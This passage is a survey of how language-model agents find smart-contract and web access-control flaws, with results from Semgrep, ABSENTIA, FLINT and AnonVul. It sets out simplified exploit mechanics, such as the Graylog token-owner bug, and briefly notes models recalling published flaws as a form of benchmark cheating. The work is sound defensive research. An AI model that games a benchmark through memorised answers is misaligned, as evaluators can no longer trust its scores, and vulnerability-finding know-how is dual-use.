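Models also benefit when an attack has been published. In CyberChainBench, Claude Opus 4.7 identified the flaw in 36.3% of older cases but 20.9% of those from 2025 onwards. Its exploitation score fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. Newer attacks may be harder, but training on reports of an old attack helps a model name the flaw more than it helps it write a working attack, which could explain the larger drop in identification.

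In *Beyond Copying*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested copying more directly. They altered contracts so that the flaw remained but the published attack no longer worked, for example by requiring customers to register before withdrawing. They then gave agents the public answers. The changes lowered success by an average of 10.9 percentage points across finding, exploiting and repairing flaws. Copying therefore explains part of the scores, at least for the six models tested, which did not include the strongest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

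None of these studies varied the length of the code alone, but a short contract probably helps because an agent can read all of it. GPT-5's runs on the 2,849 recent contracts cost an average of only $1.22 each. A contract also has to contain its own rules for paying people, because no person applies them. A model can therefore read much of the intended behaviour in the code, which it could not do with Saxe's medical database.

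The profit test is one of several plausible causes. EVMbench can't isolate the test's effect because its exploitation task uses a smaller selection of flaws than its detection task.

### Contract flaws that models still miss

Models most reliably find flaws that sit in a single function or follow a familiar pattern. In Peng, Wu and Zhou's tests, nearly every agent found six of the 22 recent flaws, including a multiplication with no check on the size of the result. All agents missed four others, and only one in eight found another five. These harder flaws typically involved several contracts, or one contract relying on another. For example, a contract might accept a message as coming from an exchange without checking that the exchange sent it.

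The older audits show the same pattern. Only one of 26 agent set-ups found a flaw in how Coinbase's digital wallet removes owners by their position in a list. Someone could repeat a valid removal request on another blockchain, where the list might be in a different order, and remove the wrong person. None of the 26 found a rounding error in Abracadabra, or either of two flaws in how the Sequence wallet checks signatures when one request contains others. Claude Opus 4.6 marked the affected part of Sequence as secure. These tests date from March 2026, and GPT-5.5's higher recall suggests that newer models would find some of these flaws.

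Models miss some flaws because of how people organise the search. *Shuttle* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises its own auditing procedure while using the same model. After eight rounds, average recall on 13 projects it had not trained on rose from 28.6% to 70.3%, at a cost of $4.92 per project. The 83 written guides that Gao and colleagues collected may help less with the hardest flaws. Of these, 41 cover reentrancy and 33 cover access control, but far fewer cover flaws that depend on how a particular financial service works.

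## Missing permission checks found by reading source code

Unlike a smart contract, a web application may not state its own rules. According to *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, web applications seldom have an explicit access-control specification, so anyone looking for a missing check has to work out the rules from the code.

An agent also has no obvious place to start, because it can search the code for a line that queries a database, but not for a check that isn't there.

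### Two pages behind one login check

Suppose an accounting site has a page for receipts and a page for invoices. In simplified form, their code is:

```
Receipt page:   require login
                find the receipt where number = requested number
                                   and customer = logged-in customer

Invoice page:   require login
                find the invoice where number = requested number
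```

A customer who asks for someone else's receipt gets nothing. A customer who asks for someone else's invoice gets the invoice.

Every line of the invoice page is ordinary code that works. To see the flaw, a reader has to notice that a condition is missing and then decide whether that matters, which depends on who owns the invoices. If the site published invoices for public contracts, the page would be correct. The reader also has to know where the application normally makes its checks, which could be in the page's own code, a shared function, the definition of a database record, or a settings file that lists all the pages. If an earlier layer already limited every query to the logged-in customer's rows, the invoice page would be safe and the extra condition on the receipt page would be redundant.

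The receipt page is a clue, because developers who protect receipts probably mean to protect invoices too. Stöckli of GitHub says models are good at spotting this kind of inconsistency.

Often a check exists but is wrong. Yang, Kang and colleagues built FLINT, which combines a language model with a conventional program analyser, and found 112 previously unknown access-control flaws in 44 of 57 popular open-source applications, confirming each with a working exploit. In 40 cases there was no check, and in 41 the code checked the wrong object. In one business-intelligence platform, for example, the code for deleting an access token (a password for programs) called a function to check whether the user had permission. But it passed that function the requester's identity as the token's owner, without looking up the real owner, so the check always succeeded. FLINT's language model reported no flaws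 when given this code and prompted to find authorization flaws.

### False reports in 2025

Since 2025, Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, has repeatedly tested how well models find IDORs. For *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), it had coding agents search 11 large open-source Python applications. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, reported 59 IDORs. Semgrep's researchers checked them by hand, in most cases by testing the running application, and found that 13 were real and the other 46 (78%) were false.

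Claude Code's best result was for IDORs, where 13 of its 59 reports (22%) were real, compared with 16% for script injection and 5% for database injection. If models were worst at permission checks, we would expect the reverse. However, 10 of the 13 real IDORs came from a single application, in which every IDOR report was correct. In the other ten applications, only 3 of 49 IDOR reports were real (about 6%), which is about the same as for database injection.

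The prompt may have encouraged false reports. It described the application as known to contain several flaws of the requested type, whether or not it had any, and included an instruction to find them all. Results also varied from run to run. Three identical searches of one application produced 3, 6 and 11 findings.

In Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025), the company sorted the same reports by how the application handled authorization:

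| Where the application makes its checks | Claude Code's reports that were real |
|---|---:|
| Nowhere | 11 of 16 |
| In the same function or file | 3 of 6 |
| Across several files, or through custom roles | 0 of 19 |
| In a framework or other layer that runs automatically | 0 of 18 |

These figures add up to 14 real reports, one more than the overall count, but the pattern is still clear. In one typical false report, a page called a function to fetch a project, and that function checked whether the user had access to the project. Claude Code found no check in the page's own code and reported a flaw. It also reported pages meant to be public, such as user profiles.

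The pattern partly results from how Semgrep defined the categories. If an application has no check at all, a report of a missing check is nearly always correct unless the data is public. The table also shows how many reports were false but not how many flaws the agent missed. GPT-5-Codex did worse overall, with 2 correct reports out of 44, but one of the two involved checks spread across files.

### Missed flaws in 2026

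To measure what models miss, Semgrep's researchers reviewed 275 places in four codebases and labelled 144 as real IDORs. *We have Mythos at Home* (Semgrep, June 2026) compared models on this benchmark. Given only a prompt that explained IDORs and suggested a search strategy, GLM 5.2 scored an F1 of 39%. The paper's table lists Claude Code at 37% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 28% with the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The text gives 32% for Claude Code, which is probably an average.

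Semgrep's pipeline lists an application's endpoints, selects the relevant code and directs the model to each endpoint. It scored 53% with Opus 4.8 and 61% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored only 20% outside the pipeline, so the surrounding software made far more difference than the choice between GLM and Claude. These figures come from a single run. In July, Semgrep's *Evaluating GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra, and Sol* (2026) reported that over ten runs the GPT-5.6 models had more than twice the recall of GPT-5.5, with somewhat lower precision.

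After the June result for GLM attracted a lot of attention, Semgrep audited its benchmark to find out whether the models had understood the flaws they reported. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) describes the tests, which ran each model five times on the hardest of the four codebases. When the researchers repaired a flaw, the models stopped reporting it. When they replaced function and variable names with meaningless ones, the models still reported 78% to 100% of the flaws they had found before. The models also almost never reported safe code that resembled a flaw. They were evidently responding to what the code did.

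However, a single scan by any of the five models found only about 15% of the codebase's 27 known IDORs. All five models found the same four flaws, some models found another four, and none found the remaining 19. Running several models therefore helped much less than it had for SpiderMonkey. Semgrep's own pipeline found 21% of the IDORs per scan, and only two of the 19 that every model had missed.

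About half of the missed flaws required following a request through several layers of code, but the others were simple. Models found the missing ownership check on the page for downloading files, but missed the same error on pages for documents, prompts and tools. Semgrep suggests that file downloads are the standard example in tutorials, which would support the view that models depend on worked examples. The misses are hard to attribute to an unwritten rule, because the same rule applied to every page: a record belongs to one user. But the audit does not show whether the models read the other pages and judged them safe or never examined them closely. Semgrep also chose this codebase because it was difficult, and it reports higher recall on the other three.

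Results for all four codebases followed in August. The figures below come from Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), except for the last row, which comes from a comparison that Semgrep (2026) published two days later:

| Set-up | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5, prompt only | 76.5% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, prompt only | 78.8% | 34.5% |
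| Kimi K3, prompt only | 76.3% | 24.4% |
| GLM 5.2, prompt only | 82.6% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompt only | 68.0% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, prompt only | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Claude Mythos in Claude Security | 80.0% | 13.9% |
| Semgrep's pipeline | 57.5% | 59.9% |

The main problem in 2025 was that most of Claude Code's reports were false. By August, most reports were real, but models missed most of the flaws. Some of the improvement in precision may come from the new prompt, which told models what to ignore, and from using four applications instead of 11.

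Anthropic's Mythos models are very good at finding memory errors, but Mythos found only 20 of the 144 flaws. This supports the popular claim less than it seems to, because Semgrep tested Mythos differently from the other models. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Claude Security, an Anthropic product that searches for many kinds of flaw at once, while the other models had a prompt written for IDORs. Semgrep also used a language model to match Mythos's findings to the known flaws, but a fixed rule for the other models. The software a model runs in can greatly affect its results, as GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied 6.5-fold across three sets of software.

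Semgrep's scores have changed considerably between rounds of testing. On 14 August, Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) reported a recall of 58.8% for Claude Opus 5, but eleven days later the figure was 38.2%. The F1 of GLM 5.2 fell from 39% in June to 27% in August. Semgrep says that the rule for matching reports to known flaws affected its results so much that it is repeating the tests. Small differences between models on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, but unaided models had low recall in every round.

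The pipeline has higher recall but also produces more false reports. On 144 real flaws, its figures work out to roughly 86 real reports and 64 false ones, compared with 20 real and 5 false for Mythos. Many of the flaws that only the pipeline found involved a check on the wrong object. For example, an application might check that a user may open a project but then delete any comment whose number the user supplies, without checking that the comment belongs to that project.

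Semgrep also has a commercial interest in these comparisons. *Catching IDORs, Broken Authorization, and Other Logic Issues with Semgrep AI-Powered Detection* (Moxon, 2025) announced the company's product for finding IDORs eight days after Semgrep published its study of why models fail at them. Semgrep acknowledges this interest and kept its pipeline out of its main tables in August for that reason. It also says it started benchmarking to learn where the pipeline performs badly, so its engineers may have improved the pipeline using these same four codebases. This objection applies less to the results for other companies' models.

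### Examining every endpoint

*ABSENTIA* provides evidence from outside Semgrep that the surrounding software matters. The system first maps the application. Agents work out which framework it uses, how it identifies users, and how it decides who may see which records. They then write search patterns that locate the endpoints, the code behind each one, the checks in front of it, and the database queries it runs.

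A separate agent examines each endpoint on the map. It lists the rules the endpoint should follow, such as "only the account that owns an invoice may read it", and looks for the code that enforces each one. It then tries to describe a request that the code would accept but the rule forbids, and reports a flaw if it succeeds. On the accounting site, an agent would examine the invoice page even if nothing about it had attracted attention.

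The researchers tested ABSENTIA on BAC-Bench, a set of 30 published access-control flaws from 25 applications. A typical application in the set has 220 endpoints and 151,000 lines of code. They used MiniMax-2.5, a model anyone can download, for each of these set-ups:

| Set-up | Known flaws found | Average number of reports | Reports confirmed by a second model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One agent searches the whole application | 3 of 30 | 6 | 74% |
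| A separate agent examines each endpoint | 18 of 30 | 119 | 41% |
| Each agent must also describe a forbidden request | 19 of 30 | 77 | 51% |

The unaided agent used an average of only 59 of its 200 steps, and in 24 of the 30 runs it reported that it had finished. CodeQL and Semgrep's conventional scanner, which both search code for patterns without a language model, found none of the 30 flaws.

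When the researchers ran ABSENTIA on the repaired versions, it stopped reporting 17 of the 19 flaws but wrongly reported the other two again. Contamination is unlikely to explain much of the result, because the flaws became public after June 2025, the latest date MiniMax gives for its model family's training data.

Of the 11 flaws that ABSENTIA missed, three were at endpoints missing from the map. For the other eight, an agent read the right code but did not report the flaw. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, found 22 of the 27 mapped flaws using the same map, compared with 19 for MiniMax-2.5, but it could not find the three at unmapped endpoints.

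The precision of 51% is probably too high. A security researcher checked a sample without seeing the second model's verdicts and confirmed 42% of the ABSENTIA reports in it. At 30 minutes per report, reading the 77 reports for one application would take almost 39 hours, or about 71 minutes per real flaw if 42% are real. Running the system cost a median of $44 per application and $316 for the most expensive one.

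Yang, Kang and colleagues tested agents that were told which endpoint to examine. They gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex tool the whole codebase for each of their 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired endpoints, and asked only about the endpoint in question. Both tools ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same model as FLINT.

| Set-up, all with the same model | Vulnerable versions reported | Repaired versions wrongly reported |
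|---|---:|---:|
| Model with an extract of the code | 46.7% | 11.1% |
| Claude Code with the whole codebase | 91.9% | 12.3% |
| Codex with the whole codebase | 97.1% | 22.9% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% |

Letting the model open other files roughly doubled its recall, and Claude Code did this with hardly any extra false alarms. The ordinary agents also distinguished vulnerable from repaired code better than FLINT, but took more time and money. The researchers then broke 31 of the repairs, for example by making the code record a failed check without stopping the request. Claude Code detected 27 of these and Codex detected 30.

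These results suggest that models can understand permission checks. They usually recognise a missing or faulty check when given one endpoint and the whole codebase, but miss most of them when they have to search an entire application. The comparison is not exact, since the test sets and models differ. Flagging the right endpoint is also easier than identifying the fault. On 41 flaws that FLINT's developers had discovered themselves, Claude Code flagged 34 of the endpoints but located the fault in the code for only 21. Codex flagged 40 and located the fault for 23.

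### The case that access control is a strength

Several companies that use models on application code regard access control as one of the things models do best. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* concludes that language models are "particularly good at finding logic bugs". Its security team ran GPT-5 models on more than 40 repositories, mostly web applications with many users. One stage suggested possible flaws, and another audited each suggestion against the code. The share that the audit accepted varied by type:

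| Type of flaw | Suggested | Accepted by the audit | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Business logic | 24 | 6 | 25.0% |
| Authentication | 91 | 15 | 16.5% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 61 | 10 | 16.4% |
| Access control, including IDOR | 241 | 38 | 15.8% |
| Script injection | 131 | 17 | 13.0% |
| Command injection | 39 | 5 | 12.8% |
| Database injection | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Memory safety | 3 | 0 | 0% |

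These rates show how often a model accepted suggestions that were also made by a model. They depend on how speculative the suggestions were, and they don't measure how many flaws the system missed. The 25% for business logic is based on six accepted suggestions, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 12% to 45%. GitHub also divides most of the types into logical and technical issues. In the audit, the model accepted 72 of 439 logical issues (16%) and 60 of 501 technical ones (12%), a small difference.

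After removing duplicates, GitHub's researchers checked the remaining 91 findings themselves. They rejected 20 as false and 52 as too minor, leaving 19 that were serious enough to report. They don't give these figures by type of flaw, but they do give examples. In WooCommerce, software for online shops, ordinary customers could read the names, addresses and phone numbers on orders that guests had placed. In Outline, a tool for shared documents, someone with permission to edit a document could give a whole group administrator rights over it, because the code checked for permission to edit instead of permission to manage users. People had overlooked some flaws like these for years.

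GitHub compares its method with traditional tools, which have difficulty finding this kind of flaw. Its table lists only three suggested memory errors, and most of the repositories used languages that prevent such errors. GitHub also suspects that its method is not very efficient at finding them.

WorkOS, which provides login services to other companies, reports in *A prompt that finds deep logic bugs* (2026) that models found serious logic flaws in its code that its existing tools and manual reviews had missed. One flaw could have let an attacker use a login code issued in one customer's environment to get into an account belonging to a different organisation. Each step was legitimate in some setting, and finding the flaw required reading several distant parts of the code. WorkOS fixed it and found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

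This example shows that models can follow authorization across a large system, which Claude Code had rarely managed in 2025. WorkOS compares models with human reviewers as well as scanners, so its claim is stronger than GitHub's. But WorkOS doesn't report recall or compare logic flaws with memory errors, and it says that finding one real flaw could take several attempts.

*Authorization Bugs Are Having Their SQL Injection Moment* (2025), by the security company ZeroPath, reports that authorization flaws made up 53% of the critical vulnerabilities the company had reported with the help of AI, and that traditional scanners found approximately none of them. ZeroPath has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells this kind of AI tool. The 53% also depends on what the company searched for and how common authorization flaws are. A system that found only one in ten authorization flaws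 could produce the same percentage if it found an even smaller share of other flaws.

Security Boulevard's *Are There IDORs Lurking in Your Code?* argues that models are good at finding authorization flaws but poor at finding injection flaws, citing false-positive rates of 95% to 100% for injection. Those rates match Semgrep's 2025 results for database injection, so the article probably adds no independent evidence. Its main comparison is again with traditional static analysis.

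These companies have good evidence that models find permission flaws that older scanners miss, and *ABSENTIA* supports that finding with a score of 19 to 0. None of this evidence shows that models find a larger share of missing permission checks than of memory errors.

*ABSENTIA* allows a rough comparison with injection flaws because it also reports the same system's results on two standard sets of injection tests. The system found 85% of the flaws in the Python set and all of those in the Java set, compared with 63% of the access-control flaws. But the injection tests are artificial programs, and the system wrongly flagged 42% of the safe Python cases and 62% of the safe Java ones. Some of the higher recall may come from flagging more code.

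### What improves the results

Telling agents where to look is the best-supported approach. In *ABSENTIA*'s tests, giving each endpoint its own agent raised the number of flaws found from 3 to 18 with the same model. WorkOS does something similar on a larger scale, using a catalogue of 24 products and about 150 features. A scheduling agent sends scans to the areas that have gone longest without one, and separate scans cover newly changed code and anything the catalogue leaves out. The company says some of its best findings came right after it improved this scheduling.

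Written policies also seem to help, though nobody in these studies measured their effect on permission checks separately. WorkOS gives its checking agent a description of who should trust whom, which risks the company has accepted, and which protections already exist. When an engineer disagrees with a verdict, another agent proposes a change to that description or to the instructions, and the change takes effect once an engineer approves it. WorkOS says these corrections have improved the system's judgement more than any new model has. That is one company's impression, but it is consistent with Claude Mythos 5 doing much better on logic flaws when it was given the broken rule. For the accounting site, one sentence saying that customers may see only their own invoices would settle the question that the code leaves open.

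Many teams also have a second agent try to refute each report. GitHub's auditing agent doesn't see the conversation that produced the suggestion, treats the suggestion as unproven, and must give a realistic attack with file names and line numbers before accepting it. It rejected 864 of 1,003 suggestions, yet people still found 20 false reports among the 91 they checked. WorkOS's checking agent rereads the code and, when it is safe, tries the attack on a disposable copy of the application. To dismiss a report, it has to name the specific protection that would stop the attack.

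In *ABSENTIA*, requiring agents to describe a forbidden request cut the number of reports by a third without reducing recall, but its effect on precision is less certain. Although the second model judged a larger share of the remaining reports to be real, the human reviewer confirmed 42% of them, compared with 43% of the reports produced without the requirement. The reviewer checked only a small sample, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

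A refuting agent can also reject real flaws, because code that resembles a check can mislead it. To guard against this, FLINT lets the language model report a missing check, but the program analyser must confirm from the code any protection the model identifies before FLINT clears an endpoint. Yang, Kang and colleagues gave the analyser 2,926 false claims about protections, and none led it to clear an access known to be unprotected.

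Because of that caution, FLINT reported some kind of finding for 385 of the 786 endpoints in five complete applications. The researchers read the 24 highest-confidence findings. Eight were real or plausible flaws, seven had little effect, and nine were wrong.

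## Business rules tested in running applications

Reading source code can suggest that a permission check is missing, but sending a request to the running application shows whether it lets the request through. The most detailed results on this kind of testing come from AnonVul, a benchmark that Yang, Xu and colleagues published in October 2026. It contains 132 real business-logic flaws from open-source software in nine programming languages. The researchers removed the product names and built an oracle for each flaw.

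### How AnonVul works

The researchers sort flaws into three tiers. Low-level flaws break the rules of the language a program runs on, such as those for memory. Generic application flaws, including injection, involve components that many applications share, such as databases, file systems and command shells. Business-logic flaws, including missing permission checks, make up the third tier, which is the only one AnonVul covers.

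One of the flaws was in Graylog, a program for collecting and searching logs. Graylog users with the Reader role may create access tokens only for their own account. A request to create a token names the account that will own it. In simplified form, the code was:

```
Faulty version:    read the new token's owner from the request
                   check that the caller may create tokens for the caller
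                   create the token for the owner

Repaired version:  read the new token's owner from the request
                   check that the caller may create tokens for the owner
                   create the token for the owner
```

A Reader who named an administrator as the owner therefore received a token with the administrator's powers. The application returned the same successful response it gives to a permitted request. To recognise the flaw, an agent has to know that the two accounts belong to different people and that a Reader is not allowed to act for an administrator.

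AnonVul's oracle for this flaw records the requests and identifies who made each one and who owns the resulting token. It reports a success only if someone without permission has obtained a working token for another account. The oracles mainly check for a change in stored data for 59 of the 132 flaws, protected content in a reply for another 59, and a side effect such as an outgoing message for the remaining 14. Yang, Xu and colleagues tested each oracle on the faulty and repaired versions. They also reviewed every attempt in the study and found no wrong verdicts.

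While building the benchmark, the researchers gave an agent a full description of each flaw and had it produce a working demonstration, which people then checked. An agent can therefore demonstrate these flaws when it is told which rule to break.

### Most attempts failed

In the main test, each system had one attempt per flaw in each setting, with a limit of 20 minutes and $5. Agents received the application's address, a task and login details, and in the grey-box setting they could also read the source code.

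| Model | Black-box | Grey-box | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.70% | 26.52% | 23.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.91% | 21.21% | 18.56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.36% | 25.00% | 18.18% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13.64% | 21.21% | 17.42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.55% | 6.82% | 5.68% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.52% | 7.58% | 4.55% |
| All six together | 11.11% | 18.06% | 14.58% |

Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 differ by only three successes in 264 attempts each, so their order means little. Every system scored higher with access to the source code, and GPT-5.4's score more than doubled. But every system missed the same 69 of the 132 flaws, with or without source code.

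The success rate for access-control flaws was 11.7 percentage points higher than for the rest of the benchmark, while the rate for flaws involving workflows or callbacks was 11.9 points lower. No system found any of the flaws that depend on interpreting meaning or context. Judging from the published averages, there were six of these flaws and 72 failed attempts to find them. "Business logic" is therefore too broad a category for a single score, because a model that is fairly good at finding missing permission checks may still be poor at finding workflows that customers can abuse.

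Agents could submit a demonstration for checking, and the share that worked varied widely between models. Kimi K2.6 submitted one in 6.4% of its attempts, and 88.2% of those submissions worked. MiniMax M2.5 submitted one in 45.5% of its attempts, but only 10.0% worked. Most failed attempts (72.1%) ended without a submission.

These scores understate how many real flaws the agents found, because AnonVul counts only the target flaw. GPT-5.4 reported four genuine defects in one application and got no credit for them.

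### Larger budgets and newer models

Yang, Xu and colleagues tested whether the limits of 20 minutes and $5 per attempt had held agents back. They chose ten of the flaws that no system had found, raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50, and added GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Eight of the 160 planned attempts succeeded, finding three of the ten flaws. Five of the eight finished within the original limits, so a second try or a newer model probably helped more than the higher limits did.

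More time often just prolonged an unproductive search. In Grav, a program for building websites, GPT-5.6 Sol spent the full hour and $27.62 testing ideas about password resets and two-factor login, none of which led to the flaw.

OpenAI's safeguards blocked all 20 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts, so its ability at this task is unknown. They also blocked one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 20 attempts. Sol succeeded in four of the other 19 and Claude Opus 4.8 in three of 20, too small a difference to rank them. Nobody appears to have published AnonVul scores for later models. Those models would probably do better, as newer models did on the logic flaws in SQLite and other libraries.

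A single attempt is also a noisy measure. The researchers reran 20 attempts from the main test. Five of the ten successes became failures, and all ten failures remained failures. The researchers chose the 20 to include these five reversals, so the results do not show how often reversals typically happen, but they do show that an agent can find a flaw once and miss it the next time under the same conditions.

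### Product names help models find flaws

Yang, Xu and colleagues removed product names because a model might recognise the software and remember its published flaws. They renamed Graylog "operations-console", rewrote the address for creating tokens and disguised 13 other details. This cut the discovery rate for the Graylog flaw by 40%.

They then tested 20 flaws with and without product names, using six models in two settings, for 240 attempts per version. Successful attempts rose from 51 (21.25%) without the names to 98 (40.83%) with them. The largest change was in Copyparty, a file-sharing program, where 2 of 12 attempts succeeded without the name and all 12 with it. In one of the attempts with the name, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled how Copyparty's search function works before it found the flaw.

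Knowing the product's name can help a model recall the published flaw, which is a form of cheating on a benchmark, or recall how the product works and who is supposed to use which function, which is ordinary expertise. In the named version, the written records of 24.2% of attempts mentioned past flaws or suspected weaknesses in the product. Endor Labs, a security company, audited its own benchmark for coding agents and found that recall from training was the most common confirmed form of cheating.

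Recall can also mislead a model. With the names restored, 64 attempts changed from failure to success, but 17 went from success to failure. When Kimi K2.6 recognised Gitea, a program for hosting source code, it spent its attempt on old Gitea flaws unrelated to the target.

The 40.83% score is more realistic for a popular open-source product, because a tester will know the product's name. The lower score is probably a better guide for a bank's private portal, whose manual is not in any model's training data.

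### Five ways to fail

The researchers read the records of all 1,353 failed attempts in the main test and gave each one a main cause. The causes differ greatly between models:

| Main cause of failure | All six models | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Did not infer the rule | 34.6% | 59.1% | 20.8% | 28.1% |
| Lost control of the test | 24.2% | 9.4% | 6.0% | 55.8% |
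| Searched in the wrong direction | 22.2% | 10.3% | 50.9% | 7.6% |
| Misjudged a result | 14.4% | 18.2% | 17.1% | 3.2% |
| Did not use evidence it had | 4.5% | 3.0% | 5.1% | 5.2% |

A model can miss a business-logic flaw because it doesn't infer the rule being broken. Gitea lets a project's owners prepare a release before publishing it, and a collaborator with read-only access must not be able to fetch it until then. One ordinary request was enough to demonstrate the flaw, but 8 of 12 attempts missed it. GPT-5.4, testing without source code, never inferred that the release was unpublished or that this collaborator should not have it. Claude Opus 4.8 inferred both under the same conditions.

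The most reliable solution is for someone to state the rule. *Anota* (2025) describes a system in which developers write their intended policy into the code as short annotations, and a fuzzer then looks for ways to violate that policy. The system rediscovered 43 known flaws and found 22 new ones. Writing the annotations takes developers' time, and the system can catch only violations of rules that they thought to write down.

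Agents can also try to learn the rules before testing. Muñoz (2026), in *Getting to “Should I?”, Instead of “Can I?”*, describes how XBOW's agents log in under different roles, such as user, manager and administrator, use the application normally, and record what each role can do. A second stage compares any suspected flaw with that record. Muñoz reports that this reduced false positives but gives no figures, and XBOW sells the system. The approach should suit Graylog, where a Reader would normally see only their own tokens. It would help less with a one-per-order discount code, because using the code once doesn't show what should happen the second time.

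Working out an application's access policy is still a problem after someone has found the flaw. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, Claude Opus 4.8 repaired 75% of 46 known flaws using feedback and a tool for finding the relevant code, but the researchers still name inferring each application's exact policy as an important next step.

In two applications, GLM 5.2 failed to create or preserve the conditions its test needed. Spree, software for online shops, had a flaw that let one anonymous shopper read another's completed order. GLM 5.2 read the relevant code, then spent 106 actions requesting orders by numbers it had made up, instead of placing an order as one shopper and trying to read it as another. In a different application, it deleted the workspace its test depended on.

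Better software around the model could prevent many of these failures. A tester could prepare two shoppers with one order each, keep a list of who owns what, and restore the application after a destructive step. Kimi K2.6 would gain the most, since these made up more than half of its failures.

In Moodle, a platform for running courses, a coordinator could read data about a group of students they were not responsible for. GPT-5.4 never tested access between groups. It looked for installation files that the server had left exposed and reported two, and these reports may have had some value.

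A checklist that pairs each role with each kind of record would at least make the agent try the right test. Experience with other flaws suggests that such coverage helps. The training company PentesterLab (2026) describes an autonomous agent that spent almost 12 hours testing phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses, and missed a flaw. A much simpler program that had a model read the code file by file found it every time. The flaw let logged-in users load files improperly, so it did not depend on an unusual business rule.

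MiniMax M2.5 misjudged a result while testing UnoPim, a product catalogue. It requested an administrator's page, received a success code and reported a flaw, although the page displayed a message that access was unauthorised.

The fix is to confirm the effect with an independent test, as AnonVul's oracles do, rather than rely on the agent's opinion. Where no such test exists, a second model can help. Thacker and JD (2026), in *we built a hackbot*, describe an agent they built to search for flaws in live services that pay for reports. About 80% of its findings were false. When they added a second agent to try to disprove the findings, the false share fell to about 60%, which would halve the time an expert spends per real flaw.

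Kimi K2.6 did not use evidence it found in n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. It found in the source code that the function for stopping a running job did not check whose job it was, but it never tried to stop another user's job.

A system could turn every such observation into a test and require the agent to run it before finishing. A flaw in Keycloak, a login service, would be harder to catch this way. It involved using a disabled account in an exchange of login tokens. Agents came across both the disabled account and the exchange feature but did not combine them in any of the 12 attempts. Neither looks suspicious on its own, so a list of suspicions might not have included them.

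Claude Opus 4.8 was the best system overall, and it rarely lost control of a test or searched in the wrong direction. Most of its failures came from not inferring the rule. This suggests that better models will solve the practical problems first, leaving unwritten rules as the main obstacle. The results with restored product names fit this explanation, because failure to infer the rule accounted for only 4.9% of the remaining failures on those 20 flaws. But each failure was assigned only one cause, and it is hard to tell from a record whether an agent misunderstood the rule or never considered the page where it applied.

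### Staying logged in with several accounts

AnonVul supplies working logins, but on live services, getting and keeping them can take more effort than the testing. Thacker and JD's agent at first worked mostly without logging in, and it found mainly minor problems and flaws that others had already reported. When they tried to log it in, sessions expired within hours and many sites rejected automated browsers. At one point, login attempts used 80% of the tokens they paid for.

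They solved this by having one agent, on an ordinary computer with an ordinary browser, only log in and keep sessions alive for the others. The system soon began finding serious flaws, including IDORs and other missing permission checks. Thacker and JD consider the change a bigger improvement than any they got from a better model.

Thacker and JD counted 126 findings in the first half of 2026. Organisations closed 14 as unimportant or invalid and 35 as duplicates. Thacker and JD call 89% of the findings confirmed, but that figure may turn out to be too high because the other 77 include reports still under review. It does not conflict with their 60% false-positive rate, which applies to the agent's raw output.

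An agent that cannot stay logged in will find flaws on public pages, such as injection through a search box, but few missing permission checks. Its results would look like evidence that models are bad at access control, even though the agent never reached the pages that needed checking. The two-account test for IDORs also requires the agent to stay logged in to both accounts. PentesterLab lists logins, sessions and two-factor codes among the routine problems that testers must solve before an agent can reach the interesting parts of an application.

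People often do the setup for these tests. Shinobi, which sells an automated tester, says its staff created accounts on some of the services it tested, while the agent registered itself on others. The staff also checked every finding by hand before reporting it. A published result may depend on hours of human work not mentioned in the headline.

Agents also often lose track of accounts in tests of whole networks, where they move from one computer to the next. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports that researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 studies and found that agents often use expired information or assign a login to the wrong person or session. In one benchmark from the review, agents handled separate stages well but had a 31% success rate across the entire process.

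The problem can stem largely from design. Markovic reports that a research system called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 test networks, while the best comparison system did so in three. The reviewers recommend recording where each login came from, who owns it, where the agent may use it and when it expires. They also warn against letting one model both carry out an action and decide whether it worked.

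Different testing systems can still find very different flaws in the same application. The security firm Doyensec ran products from Aikido and XBOW on the same two open-source applications, at $4,000 each. According to Aikido, which paid for the study, its own product found 49 verified flaws and XBOW's found 31, with only three in common. Aikido's product read the source code and XBOW's tested from outside, which may explain part of the gap. The result shows that a clean test from one product is weak evidence that an application has no flaws, but it does not measure performance on business rules, because the flaws were of many kinds.

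### Rules that come from outside the software

AnonVul's flaws all broke rules that developers later enforced in code. Some business rules depend on contracts, company policy or experience of fraud, and testing the application alone may reveal nothing about them.

Muñoz describes a mild case in which XBOW's team found a service that returned more data than they expected, but there was no documentation of what it was supposed to return. They spent about an hour searching public documents and asking people before they were reasonably confident that it was a flaw.

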